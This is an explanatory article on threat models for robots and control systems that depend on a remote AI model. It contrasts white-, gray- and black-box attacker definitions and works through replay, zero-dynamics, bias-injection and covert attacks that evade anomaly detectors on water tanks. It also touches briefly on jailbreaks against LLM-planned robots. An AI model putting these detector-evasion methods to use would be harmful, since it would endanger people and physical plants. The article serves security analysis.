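# Gray-box threat models for robots and other devices that depend on a remote AI model

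## What an attacker knows and what an attacker can reach

In a cyber-physical system, such as a robot, a car, or a water plant, software reads sensors and then moves or changes something physical. Some of these systems now leave part of their decisions to an AI model that is too large to run on the device, so the model runs on a server or in the cloud and the device reaches it over a network. An attacker can try to mislead the model, interfere with the messages between the model and the device, or tamper with the device itself.

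Engineers can't test a system against every possible attacker, so they begin with a threat model, a stated set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. A white-box attacker knows the whole target, including the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves). A black-box attacker knows nothing about the inside of the system and can only supply inputs and observe results. A gray-box attacker knows or can reach some parts of the system but not the rest. Which parts those are matters a great deal when the remote model controls a moving machine.

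### The loop

A pavement delivery robot, for example, takes a picture of the street with its camera. A small onboard computer puts the picture and the current instruction (bring this parcel to number 14) into a request and sends it over WiFi or a mobile network to a model in the cloud. The model replies with a driving plan, a short list of steps such as "forward four metres, wait, turn left". Software on the robot converts each step into wheel speeds, the motors move the robot, and the camera takes the next picture.

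*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that take their plans from large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) and divides this loop into four parts. A planning module breaks the instruction into steps, a translation module turns the steps into commands the hardware accepts, an execution module carries them out, and a feedback loop reports the result to the planner so that it can correct itself. The delivery robot's planner runs in the cloud, and the other three parts run on the robot. The channel is the path between them, which carries pictures to the planner and plans back to the robot.

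Unlike in a chatbot, the harm an instruction causes in a robot can depend on the robot's physical surroundings. Huang and colleagues point out that an instruction to move forward is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person, so a filter that scans the plan for forbidden content may not flag it. They also report in their survey that jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety training) often fail when attackers carry them over from chatbots to robots, because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that the robot does not have. Knowing the robot's command set therefore helps an attacker, even one who knows nothing about the model's weights. The next picture in the feedback loop may also lead the model to correct a single bad plan, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect may have to interfere more than once.

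### Goal, access and limits

A threat model for a device that depends on a remote AI model needs to state what the attacker wants, knows, can read and can alter, and what limits the attacker has. The attacker's knowledge takes the longest to explain, so it comes last.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, sorts attackers' goals by the kind of damage. An integrity violation makes the system do the wrong thing while it seems to operate normally, as when a robot drives off as usual but leaves the parcel at the wrong door. An availability violation denies service to legitimate users, as when the robot stands still. A privacy violation gives the attacker information about the system, its users or its data, such as the robot's pictures of people's front doors. The review also distinguishes between targeting particular victims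 and targeting anyone, and between needing one specific error and accepting any error. These distinctions affect how hard the attack is, since making the robot turn left at one chosen corner is a much narrower goal than making it take any wrong turn.

Reading access is the ability to observe data on the channel. Altering access is the ability to change, insert, delay or block data or actions. Network engineers make the same distinction between passive and active attacks. Barnes (2015), in the Internet Architecture Board document *Confidentiality Threat Model*, classifies an attack as passive if it accesses a flow of data without modifying it, even if the attacker first had to break into a device. Someone who reprograms a router to listen to the delivery robot is therefore still a passive attacker, as long as they change nothing in the robot's messages.

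Limits are the things the attacker cannot do, and they can be put into mathematics as a set. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, survey the security of wireless systems that use learned models to transmit the task-relevant meaning of data. Take a model $g$, an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$. In slightly simplified notation, their measure $W$ of the worst an attacker can achieve is

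$$W(x, y) = \sup_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}(x)} \ell\big(g(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how bad an answer is, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The supremum is the loss from the most damaging allowed change. A claim that a model is "robust" is meaningful only relative to $\mathcal{S}(x)$.

For the delivery robot, $\mathcal{S}(x)$ depends on what the attacker can reach. If he can tape a poster to a lamppost, the set is limited to changes in the part of the picture where the poster hangs. If he can replace the whole picture on its way to the cloud, the set contains every possible picture, and a model that receives a flawless image of an empty street will correctly plan for an empty street. If he instead rewrites the plan on its way back, the formula doesn't cover the attack, and making the model more robust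 doesn't help, because the model computed the right answer but the robot received a different one.

### Knowledge as a list

In the current edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers as white-box, black-box or gray-box according to what they know. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings that the developers choose before training). Black-box attackers have minimal or no knowledge of the system, though they may have query access, which lets them send inputs to the model and receive its answers. NIST gives a range of examples of gray-box attackers rather than a single definition. A gray-box attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, know the model and its parameters but not the training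 data, or have data from the same distribution as the training data and know how the system represents its inputs.

Biggio and Roli have a more exact way of saying this. They write the attacker's knowledge as a list of four items, $\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$ . $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, for the delivery robot a collection of street pictures with the right plans attached. $\mathcal{X}$ is the feature set, the form in which an input reaches the model. $f$ is the learning algorithm, including the kind of model and the objective it minimises in training, and $w$ is the trained parameters. A hat over an item marks a substitute that the attacker collected or estimated for himself. The boxes then become patterns of hats:

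- Perfect knowledge (white-box): $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$
- Limited knowledge with surrogate data (gray-box): $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$
- Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner (gray-box): $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$
- Zero knowledge (black-box): $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$

The two gray-box lines describe what the attacker does as well as what he knows. He gathers data similar to the target's training data, such as photographs of comparable streets in the robot's case. If he can query the real service, he uses its outputs to label the data. He then trains his own surrogate model on the labelled data, which lets him inspect the model completely and develop his attack on it before trying the attack on the target. Researchers use the term transferability when an attack developed on a surrogate also works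 on the target. Biggio and Roli note that attackers who know the target's algorithm sometimes use a surrogate too, because optimising an attack directly against the target can be too complex.

Under this scheme, white-box testing gives an empirical upper bound on how far performance can fall, since no attacker with the same powers to manipulate data can know more. How informative this bound is about attacks on real robots is disputed. White-box testing was never the only convention, as many studies made gray-box assumptions. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which contains an earlier version of the list, notes that security studies often assume an attacker who knows at least the algorithm and the feature representation.

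Biggio and Roli doubt that a black-box attacker ever has zero knowledge. Any user knows what task the system performs and can infer from it roughly what data the developers trained it on. If a network tells animals apart, for example, they trained it on pictures of those animals. An attacker also needs some idea of which changes to the input could affect the output. Adding code that never executes won't fool a malware detector that only analyzes what programs do when they run. If a network takes images, the attacker already knows the features, because they are the pixels.

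In the notation above, the zero-knowledge attacker differs from the gray-box attacker with a surrogate learner only by the hat over $\mathcal{X}$. If a device with a camera uses pixels as its features, the notation drops that hat and the two lines are identical. So an attacker whom one evaluator calls black-box and another calls gray-box may know the same things about the delivery robot.

The list also has gaps, because Biggio and Roli wrote it for supervised learning. A robot with a remote planner has parts that none of the four letters covers: the system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator gives a language model before any conversation), the format of the requests, the set of commands that the translation software accepts, and any check applied to a plan before it reaches the motors. An attacker may know any of these without knowing the others.

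### Position on the channel

NIST treats an attacker's capabilities separately from the attacker's knowledge. For generative models, it lists four capabilities: control over training data, query access, control over resources that the model takes in at runtime (documents, web pages) and control over the model itself. It also notes that data, code or parameters can be valuable to an attacker who cannot modify them, because strong white-box attacks require knowledge of them.

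The attacker capabilities that NIST lists concern how developers build the model, what goes into it, and the model itself. None of them covers changing a correct answer after it has left the server. Biggio and Roli define capability as influence over input data, which also excludes this kind of tampering. NIST, at least, excludes it by choice, because it assigns attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to the taxonomies of traditional cybersecurity. Someone who evaluates a delivery robot has to consider attacks outside the model too, and the theory for them is more than forty years old.

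In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can open it. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) observes that such systems usually withstand an eavesdropper who only taps the line, but that a badly designed protocol (the agreed sequence of messages between the parties) can fail against an active saboteur who impersonates users or alters messages. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) also allow the saboteur to be a legitimate user of the network, who can start conversations and exploit the replies. He may then be able to read protected messages without breaking the encryption.

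This work produced the Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the network completely but cannot break the ciphers. He can delete, replay, fake and redirect messages. According to a textbook section, *The Dolev-Yao model*, virtually all later work in protocol analysis has used this attacker. The designers of Internet protocols adopted a similar model. *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko, 2020) quotes their long-standing guidance, which assumes that the machines at both ends have not been compromised and that the attacker has "nearly complete control of the communications channel".

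If this attacker sits between the delivery robot and its cloud model, his access depends on how the messages are protected. Without encryption or authentication, he can read every picture and replace the plans with his own. If both ends encrypt properly and verify each other's identity, he can do neither, but he can still block or delay plans. He can also record Monday's plan and deliver it on Tuesday, which works unless the robot checks a counter or a timestamp. If the robot encrypts its traffic but never verifies who is at the other end, he can pose as the server to the robot and as the robot to the server. This man-in-the-middle attack lets him read and alter all the traffic despite the encryption.

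The Dolev-Yao attacker does not need to know any item in $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$, so the cloud could be running any model. Zhang and colleagues study the opposite case, in which attacks still work when encryption, authentication and error correction all function correctly, because the harm comes from how a learned model interprets a valid input. The literature on each kind of attacker does not cover the other kind.

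Four attackers on the delivery robot show that an attacker's knowledge and position can vary independently. In all four cases, the operator keeps the model's weights private, and the robot sends its messages unprotected over a shared WiFi network.

| Attacker | Knows | Can read | Can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with the delivery app | What the robot is for | His own order and the robot's movements | The text of his own order |
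| Former contractor | Architecture, system prompt and command set, but not the current weights | The model's answers to his own queries | Nothing on the robot's channel |
| Neighbour on the same WiFi | What the robot is for | Pictures and plans in transit | Pictures and plans in transit |
| Thief with a copy of the weights | Architecture and weights, but not the training data | Nothing on the robot's channel | Objects in the camera's view |

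If knowledge alone decides the label, the customer and the neighbour are both black-box attackers. Yet the neighbour can send the robot into the road without understanding machine learning, while the customer can only enter unusual text in an order form. The thief knows more about the model than anyone else in the table, but he can only attack with posters. Although he can compute on his own copy how the model will respond to them, he still has to get them into view at the right moment, and he can't alter the plan that the model returns. Control theorists avoid this confusion by putting model knowledge, the ability to read data and the ability to alter it on separate axes.

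The axes are independent as starting assumptions, but an attacker can use access to gain knowledge. The neighbour who records the channel for a month collects thousands of pictures and the plan that the model returned for each. These pairs are labelled surrogate data, the $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ of the list, and he can train a surrogate model on them. A threat model should therefore state what the attacker has at the start and how long he may watch, because he can collect far more data in a month than in an hour.

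### Disagreements about "gray-box"

If sources at least agreed on which middle ground they meant, the word might still serve as shorthand. They don't.

Zhang and colleagues define gray-box adversaries as those that observe partial internal signals. In the communication systems they survey, these signals include intermediate representations, confidence scores and the metadata that devices exchange for coordination. The definition depends on what an attacker can read, so the neighbour in the table would qualify if the cloud model attached a confidence score to each plan, even though he may not know what kind of model produced it.

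*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes a "gray-box collaborator" who has the public interface of a model plus some of its internals, such as a sketch of the architecture or a small part of the data. The paper's example is a former contractor much like the one above, and its formal definition rules out full access to the parameters. Its white-box attacker may have write as well as read permission and can manipulate training. The paper's use of "white-box" therefore includes the ability to alter the system, while NIST uses the term only for what an attacker knows.

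Huang and colleagues define a gray-box attacker as one who might know which LLM plans the robot's tasks and which interface it uses, but who lacks access to the low-level parts that involve no learning, such as motor controllers and hardware safety filters. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and the robot's complete interface and system parameters. This definition fits a physical machine better than the others do, because the motor controller often determines whether a bad plan does any damage.

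Software testers have used the term in yet another way. A gray-box tester knows part of a program's code or design, uses that knowledge to choose tests, and runs them from the outside. The tester works with the developers and uses partial knowledge as a deliberate method. When a robot manufacturer says its product passed gray-box testing, the phrase may describe only which documents the testers received and imply no assumption about an attacker.

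The same attacker can get a different label under each definition. The thief has the architecture and the weights but neither the training data nor the details of the robot's motor control. NIST would call him gray-box, since it gives a known model with unknown training data as an example, and Biggio and Roli would place him under limited knowledge for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues would call him white-box because they require only the architecture and parameters. Foundjem and colleagues would in effect do the same, since their gray-box category excludes anyone with the full parameters. Huang and colleagues would not call him white-box, because he lacks the robot's internals. The neighbour, who rewrites plans in transit, is even harder to classify. NIST would call him black-box based on his knowledge, but he does not fit the definition used by Huang and colleagues, which limits a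 black-box attacker to interacting with the robot through inputs such as voice or text.

Claims about realism are loose in the same way. Huang and colleagues call gray-box attackers a "highly realistic and dangerous middle ground" because attackers can learn a good deal from public interfaces and reverse engineering. They also call black-box attacks the most practical and common, and NIST ranks them as the most practical too. The question can't be settled without specifying what the gray-box attacker knows or can reach. Learning the name of the model behind a commercial robot may take an afternoon of reading, while obtaining a sample of the operator's private training data could require a burglary. Either would make the attacker gray-box under one of the definitions above.

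A result about the delivery robot is therefore usable only if it lists what the attacker knew and could do. In this case, the attacker knew the model's name and the command set, could send the cloud service a hundred queries, could read the channel but not alter it, and had one day. A reader can compare this list with another evaluator's item by item, so it no longer matters much whether either report's title includes "gray-box".

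## Water tanks controlled over a wireless network

Control engineers study loops like the delivery robot's, usually with much simpler machines. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) used four water tanks and two pumps that a remote computer controlled over a wireless network, with no learned model. Because a few equations describe both the water and the controller, the researchers could work out what each piece of knowledge or access lets an attacker do, then test their results by attacking the real tanks.

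Teixeira and colleagues classify attackers by three measures: how much they know about the system before the attack, which signals they can read during it, and which signals or physical parts they can alter. Stuxnet, the malware reported to have disrupted an industrial control system, ranks high on all three. It recorded and manipulated data on the control network, and its complexity suggests that its developers knew the plant well. Most earlier research had assumed attackers with extensive knowledge and access. Teixeira and colleagues asked what an attacker with less knowledge or access can do.

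### The tanks as equations

Tanks 3 and 4 stand above tanks 1 and 2. Pump 1 feeds tanks 1 and 4, and pump 2 feeds tanks 2 and 3. Tank 3 drains into tank 1, and tank 4 drains into tank 2. Two sensors measure the levels in the lower tanks and send their readings to the remote computer through a wireless relay. The computer sends pump commands back the same way.

Near a chosen operating point, the plant (the physical part of the system) approximately follows

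$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B\tilde{u}_k + F f_k + G w_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + v_k$$

Here $x_k$ lists the water levels at time step $k$, $\tilde{u}_k$ the commands that reach the pumps, and $y_k$ the sensor readings. The matrix $A$ describes how the levels change by themselves, $B$ how the pumps change them, and $C$ which levels the sensors measure. The term $f_k$ represents physical interference, such as a leak or someone opening a tap, and $F$ determines which tanks it affects. Both $w_k$, which enters through $G$, and $v_k$ are noise.

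A tilde marks a signal after it has crossed the network. The controller computes its commands $u_k$ from the readings $\tilde{y}_k$ that it receives:

$$z_{k+1} = A_c z_k + B_c\tilde{y}_k, \qquad u_k = C_c z_k + D_c\tilde{y}_k$$

The vector $z_k$ is the controller's memory of earlier readings, and the matrices with subscript $c$ are its fixed settings. Without an attack, $\tilde{u}_k = u_k$ and $\tilde{y}_k = y_k$.

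An anomaly detector runs on the same remote computer. It has no sensors of its own, so it works only from the commands sent and the readings received. From the last estimate of the water levels and the last command, it predicts the current levels, $\hat{x}^-_k = A\hat{x}_{k-1} + Bu_{k-1}$. It then corrects the prediction with the new reading and computes a residue $r_k$, the part of the reading that the corrected estimate doesn't explain:

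$$\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}^-_k + L(\tilde{y}_k - C\hat{x}^-_k), \qquad r_k = V(\tilde{y}_k - C\hat{x}_k)$$

$L$ sets how strongly a surprising reading corrects the estimate, and $V$ sets the weight of each sensor. The alarm goes off when $\|r_k\| \geq \delta_r + \delta_\alpha$, where $\delta_r$ allows for ordinary noise and $\delta_\alpha$ is a margin that keeps false alarms rare. For the tanks, these values were 0.15 and 0.25, so the threshold was 0.40.

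### The attacker in the same notation

Teixeira and colleagues describe what the attacker does at each step as

$$a_k = g(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{I}_k)$$

The attack vector $a_k$ contains all of the attacker's interference at step $k$. The set $\mathcal{K} = \{\hat{\mathcal{P}}, \hat{\mathcal{F}}, \hat{\mathcal{D}}\}$ is his prior knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector. The hats mark estimates, as in Biggio and Roli's list. The set $\mathcal{I}_k$ contains the commands and readings he has collected up to step $k$. The function $g$ is his policy, the rule that turns what he knows and reads into an action. An attacker who reads nothing has an empty $\mathcal{I}_k$ and must plan the whole attack in advance.

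His altering access appears where the false data enter the loop:

$$\tilde{u}_k = u_k + \Gamma^u b^u_k, \qquad \tilde{y}_k = y_k + \Gamma^y b^y_k$$

The vectors $b^u_k$ and $b^y_k$ are the amounts the attacker adds to commands and readings. $\Gamma^u$ and $\Gamma^y$ contain only zeros and ones, which mark the channels he can reach. If he also has physical access to the tanks, $a_k$ includes $f_k$.

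His goal is to push the plant out of its safe set $\mathcal{S}_x$, the collection of states that do no damage. The tank levels run from 0 to 30, and the safe set is

$$\mathcal{S}_x = \{x : |x_i - 15| \leq 15 \text{ for every tank } i\}$$

The attacker wins if he empties a tank or makes one overflow. He also wants the attack to be stealthy, meaning that $\|r_k\|$ stays below $\delta_r + \delta_\alpha$ at every step from the start of the attack.

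Noise makes that condition hard to check in advance. But every equation above is linear, so the residue is the sum of its value without the attack and a part $r^a_k$ that the attack causes. If the plant was running normally beforehand, keeping $\|r^a_k\|$ below $\delta_\alpha$ is enough to meet the condition, and an attacker with the right model can calculate $r^a_k$ without knowing the noise.

Stealth in this sense depends on the detector. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out that a different type of detector may catch an attack that this type misses. Teixeira and colleagues chose the threshold $\delta_\alpha = 0.25$ for illustration. A lower threshold might have caught some of the undetected attacks on the tanks, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

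### Six attacks

| Attack | Knows beforehand | Reads | Alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Nothing | Nothing | Blocks readings or commands |
| Replay | No plant model | The channels he will replay | The same channels, and usually the plant itself |
| Zero-dynamics | The exact plant model | Nothing | All pump commands |
| Local zero-dynamics | The exact model of one part of the plant and its effect on the rest | Nothing | Commands to that part |
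| Bias injection | How constant offsets eventually affect the levels and the residue | Nothing | Some commands, readings or both |
| Covert | At least a plant model | Commands and readings | Commands and readings |

In a **denial-of-service** attack, the attacker only has to stop messages, so he doesn't need to read them or have a model of the system. The operator will easily notice the missing messages but may blame a poor wireless connection. On the tanks, starting about 100 seconds into the run, the attack blocked each sensor message with probability 0.9, and the controller reused the last reading it received. The residue rose but stayed below the threshold, and the water levels barely changed.

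The tanks drain and settle by themselves, which explains the mild result. Teixeira and colleagues cite a theorem for this way of handling lost messages. If the loop is stable without the attack, and the plant and controller don't diverge when the readings stop, then random losses at any rate below 100% leave the loop stable. The theorem doesn't cover a machine that needs constant correction, such as a robot balancing on two wheels.

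In a **replay attack**, the attacker records readings while the plant runs normally, then sends them to the controller while he tampers with the plant. Because he has read access, he doesn't need a model of the plant to predict normal readings, but he can only replay channels that he has recorded.

The attacker wanted to steal water from tank 4. At about 90 seconds he began replaying old readings from sensor 2, and at about 100 seconds he opened a tap on tank 4. The tank was empty by the time he closed the tap at about 180 seconds. He continued the replay until about 280 seconds, when the system had returned to its original set point, and the residue never reached the threshold.

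The attacker did need to know how the tanks were connected. Sensor 1 was still sending true readings, so he had to steal water without changing the level in tank 1. Tank 4 drains only into tank 2, so the missing water affected only the sensor he was replaying. If he had drained tank 3, sensor 1 would have registered the loss. A sketch of the pipes is enough to work this out, without any of the numbers in $A$ or $B$, and an attacker who replays every sensor doesn't need the sketch.

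**Zero-dynamics.** Some plants have a pattern of inputs whose effects cancel at every sensor while the state inside keeps moving. Control theorists call the factor $\nu$ by which such a pattern changes at each step a zero of the plant, and the attack follows

$$a_k = a_0\,\nu^k$$

where $a_0$ fixes how much of the pattern goes to each pump. If $|\nu| < 1$, the attack dies away. If $|\nu| > 1$, it grows geometrically: with $\nu = 1.1$, it is about 117 times its initial size after 50 steps.

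Increasing the flow from pump 1 sends more water directly into tank 1, while reducing the flow from pump 2 sends less water into tank 1 through tank 3. These changes can cancel at sensor 1. At sensor 2, the reduced direct flow from pump 2 and the increased flow through tank 4 can also cancel. The readings for the lower tanks then stay steady while tank 3 empties and tank 4 fills. To balance the flows at every step, the attacker needs the exact $A$, $B$ and $C$ and control of both pumps. He doesn't need to read any data, since he calculates the whole sequence in advance. He also doesn't need to know the controller or the detector, because the readings they receive do not change.

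The attack on the tanks began at about 30 seconds and emptied tank 3 by about 55 seconds. The residue rose slightly at the start, as the theory predicts, because the cancellation is exact only from one particular starting state. Soon after the tank ran dry, pump 2 reached the limit of its range and the plant no longer followed the linear equations. The effects then stopped cancelling and the alarm went off, after the attacker had already reached his goal.

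The replay attacker, with no plant model, therefore emptied a tank without triggering the alarm, while the attacker with a perfect model triggered it. The replay attacker also physically controlled a tap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, but it does show that access can substitute for knowledge of the plant.

**Local zero-dynamics.** Teixeira and colleagues next divide the plant into a part the attacker knows and a part he doesn't, with states $x^1$ and $x^2$:

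$$x^1_{k+1} = A_{11}x^1_k + A_{12}x^2_k + B_1 a_k, \qquad x^2_{k+1} = A_{21}x^1_k + A_{22}x^2_k$$

The attacker knows $A_{11}$ (how his part of the system evolves), $B_1$ (how his commands act on it), $A_{21}$ (how it affects the other part) and $C_1$ (how it shows up in the sensor readings). He doesn't know $A_{12}$, $A_{22}$ or how the other part shows up in the readings. He therefore looks for an attack pattern whose effects cancel both at the sensors, so that $C_1x^1_k = 0$, and at the boundary between the two parts, so that $A_{21}x^1_k = 0$. Such an attack never disturbs the other part, so he doesn't need its equations.

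An employee who knows one pumping station in a water network could fit this description, but he would need to know that station exactly. The extra condition at the boundary also rules out some patterns that would work for someone with the full model. The paper reports no experiment for this attack.

**Bias injection.** Here the attacker adds a constant offset and phases it in slowly, because detectors handle slow faults badly. He needs two matrices: $G_{xa}$, which gives the eventual shift in the plant's state for any constant offset $a_\infty$, and $G_{ra}$, which gives the eventual residue. The worst stealthy offset solves

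$$\max_{a_\infty} \|G_{xa}a_\infty\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G_{ra}a_\infty\| \leq \delta_\alpha$$

The largest hidden shift is proportional to the margin $\delta_\alpha$. If some offset moves the plant but eventually leaves no residue, the maximum is infinite. The two matrices contain much less information than a full model because they omit how the system moves from one steady state to another. However, they depend on the controller and the detector as well as the plant, whereas the zero-dynamics attacker could ignore the controller and the detector.

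In the experiment, the attacker altered the commands to pump 1 and the readings from sensor 1. The offset started to grow at about 70 seconds, and tank 4 overflowed at about 225 seconds. The attacker then slowly removed the offset, and the system was back at its set point by about 350 seconds without an alarm.

**Covert.** Teixeira and colleagues place the covert attack at the far corner of their space but don't work it out or test it. It comes from Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*. The attacker adds his own commands to the controller's, uses a model to predict their effect on the readings, and subtracts that effect before the readings reach the controller. In the simplest version of Smith's scheme, the controller receives

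$$\tilde{y} = P u + (P - \Pi)\,\nu_a + \text{noise and disturbances}$$

where $P$ is the real plant's response to commands, $\Pi$ is the attacker's model of it, $u$ is the controller's command, and $\nu_a$ is what the attacker adds. If $\Pi = P$, the middle term vanishes and the readings are the same as without an attack.

Teixeira and colleagues write that the covert attack requires full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector, but Smith requires only a model of the plant. His derivation supports him. It doesn't involve the controller, and the detector can't detect the attack because the readings it receives are unchanged. Smith also lets the attacker read both channels, but in this simplest version the attacker's calculation doesn't use that access. On a digital network, the attacker would still have to open each message to add to the number inside.

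Smith simulated the attack on two irrigation canals, two and four kilometres long. From minute 50, the attacker held the water in the first canal 0.1 metres below the controller's target. When the controller raised the target from 0.64 to 0.94 metres at minute 300, the real level rose but stayed 0.1 metres too low, while the readings matched the target. The largest sign of the attack in the readings was a ten-minute deviation of 0.03 metres in the second canal. The simulation had no sensor noise, and Smith expected noise and small disturbances to hide a deviation of that size.

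### A covert attack with the wrong model

The term $(P - \Pi)\,\nu_a$ is what an attacker pays for a wrong model, and in a small enough system anyone can calculate it by hand. Take a plant with one state and no noise, which the sensor measures directly:

$$x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k) + u(k)$$

It starts at zero. No controller responds to the readings, so the attack runs in open loop. The detector raises an alarm if the reading moves 1 or more away from zero. The attacker believes the coefficient is 0.88.

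The attacker adds a constant 1 to the input. The state climbs until the 10% it loses at each step equals the 1 it gains, so it settles at $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. His model assumes a 12% loss and settles at $1/(1 - 0.88) \approx 8.33$, so he subtracts that amount from the reading. The remaining 1.67 stays in the reading and is enough to trigger the alarm.

The plant is linear, so everything scales with the injection. If he adds $a$, the visible part approaches $1.67a$ from below, and he stays hidden as long as $a < 0.6$. The real shift then stays below 6. For a true coefficient $\alpha$, a believed coefficient $\hat{\alpha}$ and an alarm threshold $\tau$, the limit on hidden damage is

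$$\frac{\tau\,(1 - \hat{\alpha})}{|\alpha - \hat{\alpha}|}$$

| Attacker's model | Shift he hides per unit injected | Shift that shows | Injection must stay below | Hidden damage stays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.88 | 8.33 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.89 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

Extra knowledge raises the limit much more near the top of the range. Improving the model from 0.80 to 0.88 raises the limit by 4, while improving it from 0.88 to 0.89 raises it by another 5. A threat model that specifies only "partial knowledge of the plant" could refer to any of the middle rows.

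These limits apply to an attacker who wants to stay hidden forever. If he injects 1 and accepts that the alarm will eventually go off, the visible part reaches the threshold at step 18, when the real shift is about 8.5. An evaluator should therefore report both whether the alarm went off and how much damage was done before it did. A report that included only the alarm would make the zero-dynamics attack on the tanks look like a success for the defender.

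Smith suggests that in practice an attacker's model is good enough if its error is smaller than the errors the controller was built to tolerate. A model that accurate keeps the loop stable, but a detector with a better model may still raise an alarm. An error of 0.02 in the coefficient would be harmless to most controllers, but here it limits the attacker to 6.

### What is known about imperfectly informed attackers

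Most of the field still assumes that the attacker has the exact model. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews about two decades of work on measuring the security of such systems and calls this assumption unrealistic, though useful as a worst case. It isn't useful for covert attacks, because the damage is then unlimited, as in the last row of the table. A finite estimate of the damage requires specifying how the attacker's model is wrong.

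The operator may not know the plant exactly either, so Anand and colleagues distinguish four cases, according to whether each side knows the true plant or only a set of plausible ones. They consider it realistic that both are uncertain. The operator's uncertainty matters because he may attribute a strange residue to his own modelling error, when with an exact model he would recognise an attack.

For an attacker who knows only a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible plants, the review defines the risk as

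$$R = \sup_{a}\; \mathcal{R}_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\big[\, J(P, a)\cdot \mathbb{I}(\text{no alarm on } P)\,\big]$$

$J(P,a)$ is the damage that attack $a$ does to plant $P$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the attack stays below the alarm threshold on that plant and 0 otherwise, so damage from an attack that triggers an alarm doesn't count. $\mathcal{R}$ combines the results for all the plausible plants into one number, such as their average.

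In the one-state example, suppose the attacker knows only that the coefficient is 0.88, 0.90 or 0.92, and he uses the middle value. If the true value is 0.92, each unit of injection shifts the state by 12.5, of which he hides 10 and leaves 2.5 visible. To stay hidden in all three cases, he must inject less than 0.4. If the true value is 0.90, his model is perfect and he could do unlimited damage, but he doesn't know that, so he keeps the shift below 4. An attacker who accepts a one-in-three chance of staying hidden has no such limit. The threat model should therefore include how much risk of detection the attacker will accept, as well as what he knows.

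An attacker may also need altering access to several actuators. Anand and colleagues give an example from a standard 14-bus test model of a power grid, in which an attacker starts with one generator and wants to leave the residue at exactly zero. He must control two further actuators if he starts with one of the generators, and six if he starts with another. The review warns that such counts can change drastically when the system's parameters change, for instance when a small local network disconnects from the grid.

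Like the neighbour who records the delivery robot's channel, a man-in-the-middle attacker on a control network can start with no model of the plant or controller and learn what he needs from access to the channel. Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks*, though only in simulation and for noise-free linear dynamics.

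A defender can interfere with an attacker's attempt to learn the plant's model. Abdalmoaty, Anand and Teixeira (2022), in *Privacy and Security in Network Controlled Systems via Dynamic Masking*, consider an attacker who initially knows only the plant's order (the number of state variables) and that it has at least one zero. He eavesdrops, fits a model to the data and uses it to prepare a zero-dynamics attack. In their design, software at the plant replaces the plant's predicted response in the transmitted readings with the response of an invented plant, and matching software at the controller reverses the change. The eavesdropper then learns the invented plant, so more data doesn't help him. In one example, the real zero is 1.1, and the attacker's estimate is too high by an amount the operator chose. Under stated conditions on the invented plant, an attack built on the wrong zero triggers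 the alarm. The two copies of the software must stay synchronised and out of the attacker's reach for the defence to work.

### Learned controllers

The linear equations do not hold for a robot with a remote AI model, because the remote model replaces the linear controller, and the robot and its surroundings replace the linear plant. These two changes have different consequences.

Replacing only the controller with a neural network would leave the four tanks exposed to both Smith's attack and the zero-dynamics attack. Smith states that his results still hold if the controller is nonlinear or changes over time. If the readings are the same as without an attack, any controller that depends only on those readings will behave as it would have anyway. The same reasoning applies to the zero-dynamics attack.

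The bias-injection calculation doesn't apply to a learned controller. $G_{xa}$ and $G_{ra}$ describe the whole loop, including the controller, and they exist because a linear loop responds to a constant offset in the same proportion wherever it is operating. A learned controller may not respond to an offset in one situation and may respond too strongly to it in another. The attack may still work, but the formula no longer gives its worst case. The guarantee for denial of service doesn't apply either, because the theorem behind it covers only linear loops.

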